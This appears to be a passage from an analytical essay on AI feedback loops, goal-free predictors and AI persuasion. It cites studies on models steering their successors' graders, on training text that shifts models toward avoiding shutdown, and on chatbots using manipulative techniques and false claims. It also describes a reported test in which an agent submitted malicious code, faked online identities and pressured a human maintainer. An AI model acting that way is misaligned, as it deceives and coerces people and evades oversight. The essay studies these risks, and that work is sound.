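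They ran this loop with an image generator that could produce ten classes of picture. When the simulated users initially wanted aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent to more than 95 per cent in 20 rounds. Cats likewise came to dominate when users initially wanted cats. These users wanted a single class from the beginning, and their tastes moved only 1 per cent of the way each round, so the experiment is better evidence that a loop locks in an existing taste than that it creates a new one.

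Adding data from outside the loop changes the result. When real photographs made up 90 per cent of the training data, the classes stayed close to even, whichever class the users had preferred. Wei and colleagues also prove that enough outside data leads to the same outcome from any starting point. With the settings in their main experiments, the proof applies only if no more than about one image in ten billion is user-picked, but the experiment remained stable with one in ten.

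*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a limited amount of real data does not protect a model when some people choose among its outputs maliciously. For language models, Hardt shows that a small share of fresh human text is enough in principle. If 10 per cent of each round's data is fresh human text, the model's distance from human text shrinks by 10 per cent a round. This assumes that the model has not changed the people who write that text. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that biased writing assistants shift their users' opinions, and what those users write later would still count as human text.

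### What later models learn from text about AI

Models also learn from what people write about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the training text about AI systems. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served an aim such as avoiding shutdown or gaining power.

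| Training text | Share of misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% |
| About 1% added, showing AIs behaving badly | 51% |
| About 1% added, showing AIs behaving well | 9% |

The added text described situations like those in the questions. On questions the text did not cover, the ordinary model chose badly 40 per cent of the time and the model with good examples 6 per cent, but the bad examples made no difference. Much of the benefit of the good examples survived later safety training. These are multiple-choice answers from fairly small models, so they are better evidence of how a model predicts an AI assistant would behave than of how the model itself would act with real power.

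This text shows one step in the loop, although none of it came from people whom an earlier version had influenced. News, fiction and research papers describe what deployed AIs do, and models that learn from them may come to behave the same way, even if no one rewarded that behavior.

A harmless habit passed more directly between OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. In remarks quoted by PC Gamer, the company explained that once a style has been rewarded, later training can spread it, especially if developers reuse the outputs as training data. The habit declined after OpenAI withdrew a "Nerd" personality for ChatGPT, but GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone noticed the problem, had it too. A slight tendency to make A sound better than B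 would be much harder to notice than mentions of goblins, which are easy to count.

### A model that aims at its successors

A model might also choose its outputs for their effect on later models, which would be more worrying. Chatbot training is one place to check whether anything rewards this. Developers often score a chatbot's answers with a reward model, a second network that replaces human raters, and retrain it on ratings of the latest chatbot's answers. The chatbot therefore affects the reward model that will later score it.

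*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) splits the effect of a change in the chatbot on its eventual score into two parts. The first treats the grader as fixed. The second, the *parameter-steering* part, comes from the way the chatbot's answers alter the retrained grader. Standard training calculates only the first part, so it gives the chatbot no credit for steering the next grader.

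Gauthier and colleagues regard this omission as a flaw. A short-sighted chatbot exploits the grader's mistakes, and in their simulations retraining then reinforced those mistakes. Taking the steering part into account prevented this in the simulations and with a language model of about one billion parameters. But they assume that people's true judgement is fixed. A far-sighted chatbot then benefits from avoiding answers that the grader overrates, because honest feedback will correct the grader. If the chatbot could also change people's true judgement, it could benefit from doing so.

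Training on frozen data also doesn't reward a Predictor for steering that data, so it would try to manipulate future data only if it had acquired a goal in some other way. In a related scenario from Tice and colleagues, a model designing its successor can pass on either its developers' goals or its own.

The effect of an attempt at influence depends on how people react. In the ordinary A-or-B example, each retraining halves any deviation, so if a model forecast 0.7 instead of 0.6, its successors would forecast 0.65, then 0.625, and the effect would fade. With the applicants who follow the crowd above 0.5, a single forecast of 0.5 could permanently move them from 30 to 90 per cent. Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee for one Predictor and leave interactions between several to future work.

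### What the safeguards cost

The simplest protection is for the office never to train on data from after its first release. The forecast then stays at 0.3, and the share choosing A stays at 45 per cent instead of climbing to 60. This prevents the drift from building up, but the forecast still affects everyone who reads it. The office's data also becomes more out of date each year. If A's share without a forecast fell by two points a year, after ten years the office's estimate of that share would be 20 points too high, and its records would contain no sign of the error.

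A cut-off also has to predate the effects of other companies' models. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) points out that developers train on web data containing the outputs of many models, and studies how users' choices about one model's outputs can affect another model.

The office could keep learning if it excluded AI-influenced records, but it would first have to identify them. Tice and colleagues used lists of terms to filter text *about* AI, which flagged 9.3 per cent of their main training data, but the record of an applicant who enrolled because of a forecast looks like any other. Even if the office knows who saw a forecast, excluding them may leave only the few applicants who never asked for advice, and they may want different things. Tice and colleagues got much better results by adding good examples than by removing text, but choosing data for their effect on the model's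 behaviour fits badly with Bengio and colleagues' requirement that the data be neutral.

Marking records wastes less. Contextualization already attaches a source and a date to each claim, and the office could add which forecast each applicant saw. A later Predictor could then learn that forecasts raise the share choosing A, instead of attributing the increase to enthusiasm. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) develops ways to estimate how strongly a deployed model shifts its own future data, including for language models that learn from their own outputs. But to separate the effect of forecasts from other changes, the office needs some applicants to see different forecasts, or none, in the same year. The marks would also miss indirect influence, such as when an applicant who never saw a forecast follows a sister who did.

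Collecting outside data costs money, which Wei and colleagues try to minimise. In one test, they wanted each of four rare classes of picture to remain at least 8 per cent of the output. An even mixture of real pictures achieved this at a cost of 65,600 units per round, compared with about 44,000 for a mixture designed to meet the target.

An office that never chooses models by their results after release removes outer selection, but it also gives up the most natural test of a forecaster and may keep a bad model for longer. It can recover part of that test by judging later models only on forecasts hidden at random, as with a counterfactual oracle. But applicants whose forecasts were hidden may still have been influenced by earlier forecasts through the people around them.

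The rule is easy to break by accident. By May 2025 the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had gone through five major updates, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025). With each update, a team can keep what users liked and drop what they complained about. The team may see this as ordinary maintenance, but over many versions it has the same effect as a selection rule.

### Customers as the outer layer

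Suppose every company obeys the rule, and the town council buys predictions from three of them. After a year, the council renews the contract of the company whose forecasts had the smallest error. It has then made the comparison that the companies were not allowed to make, and it will tend to pick the company that exaggerates. Buyers' choices are a form of outer selection whenever they depend on results that the product itself influenced. If buyers judge by applicants' satisfaction instead of accuracy, selection favours whatever makes applicants easiest to satisfy.

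The pressure builds up only if later products inherit the winner's advantage. Population-based training passes it on completely because the algorithm copies the whole learner. Companies that train every Predictor from scratch towards the same posterior would pass on much less, since an accidental exaggeration in one model might not recur in the next except through its effect on the data. The scaffold's rule for choosing among several self-fulfilling forecasts, however, is ordinary code, which the winning company will keep and its rivals may copy.

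This selection by buyers is probably weak and noisy, because buyers also care about price, speed and reputation, and because there are far fewer products than learners in a simulated population. It is also harder to stop. An auditor can check whether a developer chose a model for its effects on people, but a ban on developers doing this would not bind their customers.

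## Being able to manipulate and having a reason to

The council that buys the predictions also decides how to use them. If it wants to fill spare places on course A, an accurate model of how applicants respond to what they read would help, whatever the company that trained the model intended.

An AI system can have the ability to manipulate people or an incentive to do so without having both. A crude recommender may have a strong incentive to shape its readers' tastes but no effective way to do it. A model that predicts human behaviour very well may have no such incentive, yet still contain everything someone else would need to manipulate people.

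### The knowledge that both designs need

The employment office's adviser has to know that pressured applicants say "A", or it will take a pressured "A" at face value. It therefore also knows that it could get applicants to say "A" by pressuring them, although an adviser with the right score has no reason to.

A goal-free predictor needs similar knowledge, because the guardrail can't block a manipulative message unless the Predictor can foresee its effect. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to be good at honestly predicting what agents will do, including agents that plan and deceive, without itself being an agent that chooses its predictions for their effects.

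### Ranking a thousand messages

Suppose a clerk has a language model write 1,000 short messages about course A. For each message m, a program asks the Predictor for

Q(the reader will agree to take A | do(message = m))

and then sends the message with the highest probability. The Predictor answers all 1,000 questions honestly, and nobody trains it on the results, so its training can still be consequence-invariant. Yet the system as a whole now searches for the most persuasive message, and a more accurate Predictor makes the search more effective.

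The size of the gain depends on how much the messages differ. If their true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the Predictor's scores have correlation r with those effects, the best-scoring of n messages beats the average one by about

r × σ × m(n),

where m(n) is the expected largest value among n draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.63 for 12 messages and 3.24 for 1,000. Suppose 30 per cent of readers agree after an average message, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A perfect Predictor would raise the share to about 46 per cent, and one with a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to 38.

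If the program sent the message with the *lowest* score instead, the share would fall to about 14 per cent with a perfect Predictor. The Predictor would give the same 1,000 answers in both cases, and the only difference would be the one line of the program that contains the goal.

Scientist AI already has components that could do this job. In the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, a generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and a neutral estimator judges them. They accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the estimator can evaluate them. This safeguard works when the estimator judges whether an argument is true, but if it judges whether a reader will believe the argument, it will correctly give a high score to a misleading argument that persuades.

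### How persuasive current models are

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used message ranking with real people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, also published in *Science*. The study involved 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot instructed to change their view, and rated their agreement again. After conversations averaging nine minutes, they had moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the chatbot's side than people who had no such conversation.

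The researchers also measured what made the chatbots more persuasive.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one, thought to be the same size | 3.50 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies at each turn, with open models | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
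| Choosing the best reply, with models that developers had already tuned | 0.63 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move a person's opinion. The chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies at each turn, and the person saw only the one predicted to move them most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the effect of the older and much larger GPT-4o. Training open models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect on persuasion.

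The selection method helped less with developers' own models, possibly because their draft replies were too similar (a small σ in the formula above). The scoring model was not a goal-free predictor like Bengio's, but the method needs only its predictions, so an honest predictor could replace it.

Persuasiveness often came at the expense of accuracy. Choosing replies by their predicted effect reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points in the open models. For the most persuasive combination of methods, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, with almost 30 per cent of claims inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent across the experiments. The false claims don't seem to have made the messages more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable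 claims, true or false, predicted persuasiveness. A system that ranks messages by agreement may therefore become less truthful even if nobody wants it to lie and lying doesn't make it more persuasive.

More recent experiments have tested actions as well as opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models tried to get people to sign real UK petitions and had a sizeable effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that frontier AI was more persuasive than human experts who had prepared and had incentives to do well. One of its tests measured whether people would donate £1, which is weak evidence about larger commitments. The paper also notes that studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

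These are large effects for a short conversation, but the conditions favoured the chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with an AI. In one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained a month later.

### Ability on instruction and tendency without it

In all of these experiments, the model was told to persuade, so the results measure what it can do on instruction. They also show how readily models accept such an instruction. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed in every conversation to argue for or against policies on immigration and the minimum wage.

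In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind tried to separate a model's ability to manipulate from its tendency to do so. In the study, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some read one-sided information cards. Others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In one version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

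The researchers found the techniques in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies in the policy conversations when the instructions asked for them, and in 8.8 per cent when the model had only the goal. But using them more often did not reliably change more minds. On policy, both versions of the model beat the cards, with no significant difference between them. On investments, the instruction to manipulate strengthened more people's existing views, but made no significant difference to how many switched sides or staked money. On supplements, the model with only a goal did worse than the cards at strengthening views.

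People were less likely to move towards the model's position after the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so after it disparaged other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These correlations don't show that the techniques caused the difference.

The 8.8 per cent figure comes closest of these results to measuring unprompted manipulation, since nobody asked the model to use the techniques. But the model still had a hidden goal that it could reach only by changing someone's mind, so the result doesn't show what a model would do without such a goal, let alone what a goal-free predictor would do. HumanAgencyBench, which measures whether assistants push users away from their stated values, comes closer to testing an unprompted tendency in ordinary use.

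A goal can also lead to manipulation even if it has nothing to do with persuasion. *AI Safety* describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent had to attack a simulated computer system. The agent submitted malicious code to a real software project that it judged might help. It then invented online identities to make the change look popular, and sent misleading messages pressing the project's human maintainer to accept it. The institute had switched off some safeguards to see what the agent could do, so the case doesn't show how often this happens.

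### Removing the incentive and leaving the ability

One position is that removing the incentive to manipulate is enough, because ability alone doesn't determine what a system aims for. It rests on Fornasiere and colleagues' account of agency, which treats intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness as matters of degree. A weighing scale has almost no affordances because it can only display a number, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. A classifier trained to match its data has no goal in their sense, but one whose training counts mistakes about one class double has a preference. They argue that removing any one of the three greatly reduces the risk.

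If the training works as intended, the Predictor has no reason to skew its 1,000 scores in favour of A. That removes a danger that would be very hard to detect, because a clerk cannot check whether a persuasive system is skewing its answers for its own purposes.

On this account, the protection does not extend to the complete system. The message-ranking program gives the system a goal and an email account gives it affordances, so it has all three parts of agency even though the Predictor has not changed. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that a language model without goals "can easily be given goal-directedness" by the software around it.

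The main drawback of this position is that it leaves a powerful tool in place, and every improvement in the Predictor's understanding of people makes that tool better by improving the ranking.

### When someone else supplies the goal

Critics of that position expect users, operators or scaffolds to supply the goal that the predictor lacks. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin said to Bengio that anyone could ask the predictor whether each action would achieve a goal, then take the action with the highest probability of success.

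Bengio agreed, and said he plans to build an agent in much this way. The program would request the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. He is more worried about a separate, smarter system that learns to find the guardrail's mistakes. He proposes having one network both choose actions and predict harm, training it so that its choices don't exploit uncertainty in the harm estimates, and rejecting questions when the network has too little confidence in its answer.

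That reply is reasonable for accidents, but an operator could still leave out the safety goal. Bengio's guarantee does not cover this misuse, although he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power, partly by shaping public opinion, is probably a greater danger than AI escaping control.

The persuasion experiments support the critics. The models did not refuse to act as persuaders, and choosing among a dozen replies made a small, freely available model as persuasive as a leading commercial one from the year before. Someone who wants to manipulate people can already do so without Scientist AI, though a more accurate predictor would help them.

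A system can have a reason to manipulate people even if its goal isn't to persuade anyone. If the office tells its scaffold to reduce complaints, the highest-scoring action might be to fix course B's timetable, or to send unhappy students a message that convinces them their complaints would fail. A scaffold that considers every available action will consider those that work by changing people, unless its designers exclude them.

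Bengio and colleagues do not include persuasiveness among the acceptable criteria for a scaffold, and an auditor would easily spot a line of code that picks the most persuasive message. Spotting the problem in "reduce complaints" would take more thought, and nobody audits a scaffold that an operator writes in secret.

Fornasiere and colleagues therefore say that access to the system will need to be restricted and regulated. Bengio also wants countries to agree not to use advanced AI to dominate one another. But governments and large companies would probably be among those allowed access, and they have some of the strongest reasons to shape what people think. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that powerful actors with privileged access to persuasive methods could gain a substantial advantage.

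### Limiting questions and data

A third approach is to limit the ability itself. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version may be safe if users can ask only about facts and cannot ask about the behaviour of agents. For example, users could not ask what an expert chemist would do in their position to make LSD.

A strict version of the second rule would stop the clerk from scoring messages by whether "the reader will agree". It would also stop the employment office from asking whether an applicant will choose A, the question it bought the system to answer. Many questions don't mention people but have answers that depend on what people do. Fornasiere and colleagues list "Will implementing this policy decrease carbon emissions?" as a useful question, and its answer depends on drivers and companies. A clerk could likewise ask how many places on A will be full next month if leaflet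 17 goes out, and repeat the question for 1,000 leaflets. A filter loose enough to allow the emissions question might also allow the leaflet questions.

The rule also would not remove the ability from the model. The guardrail depends on predictions of how people will react, so the Predictor must still be able to make them. In the three-part account, the rule limits affordances, or what users can do with the system, rather than intelligence. It fails if someone can access the Predictor without going through the public interface.

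Designers could instead withhold personal data to stop the system tailoring its messages to each reader. This would have achieved little in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who gave models people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some cases their age, gender and politics. No form of personalisation added more than one point. Without the data, the clerk could also still rank messages for the average applicant and send everyone the best one.

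That average may hide the people at greatest risk. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the therapy chatbot used background descriptions of users to identify those it could exploit. Withholding the descriptions might have protected those users. But a careful adviser would use the same information to treat vulnerable users more gently, and a guardrail would need it to predict who might come to harm.

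Withholding data also makes systems less useful. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, reports that personalised models beat others by 15 to 30 per cent on one set of tasks. She argues that people with unusual needs lose most when a model serves an average user, for example when it gives medical information without considering how much the patient already understands. She accepts that personalisation creates a risk of psychological manipulation, but thinks that fixed safety limits can manage it. Withholding data would reduce an objective-uncertain agent's usefulness even more, because it can't serve a person's objective without learning about that person.

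### What a guardrail can catch

A guardrail blocks particular uses of an ability without removing it. Here it would block the winning message if sending it raised the log-odds of a harmful event too much.

Small effects can add up. Suppose the harmful event is that an applicant drops out of A in debt, and its probability is 10 per cent if she receives no message. A message that raises this to 12 per cent adds about 0.2 to the log-odds, so a threshold of 0.3 would allow it. Ten such messages, each adding the same amount, would raise the probability to about 46 per cent. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting a fixed risk budget for the whole series and dividing it among the releases, but they leave the details to future work.

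Ranking also makes the guardrail's mistakes more harmful. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 messages would do harm and the guardrail catches 95 of them. If harmful messages tend to be more persuasive, the program is likely to send one of the five the guardrail missed. Google DeepMind's mixed results on manipulative techniques suggest that harmful messages will not always be more persuasive, but the program would find the cases where they are.

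The hardest part is deciding what to block. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of harmful event to the designers and call it very difficult. A guardrail that checks only for debt or injury would pass a message that merely turned a doubtful applicant into a contented student of course A. To block that message, the designers would have to count some changes of mind as harms in themselves, and people disagree about which ones. If they counted every message that changes an applicant's choice as harmful, the guardrail would also block the news that course B has lost its tutor.
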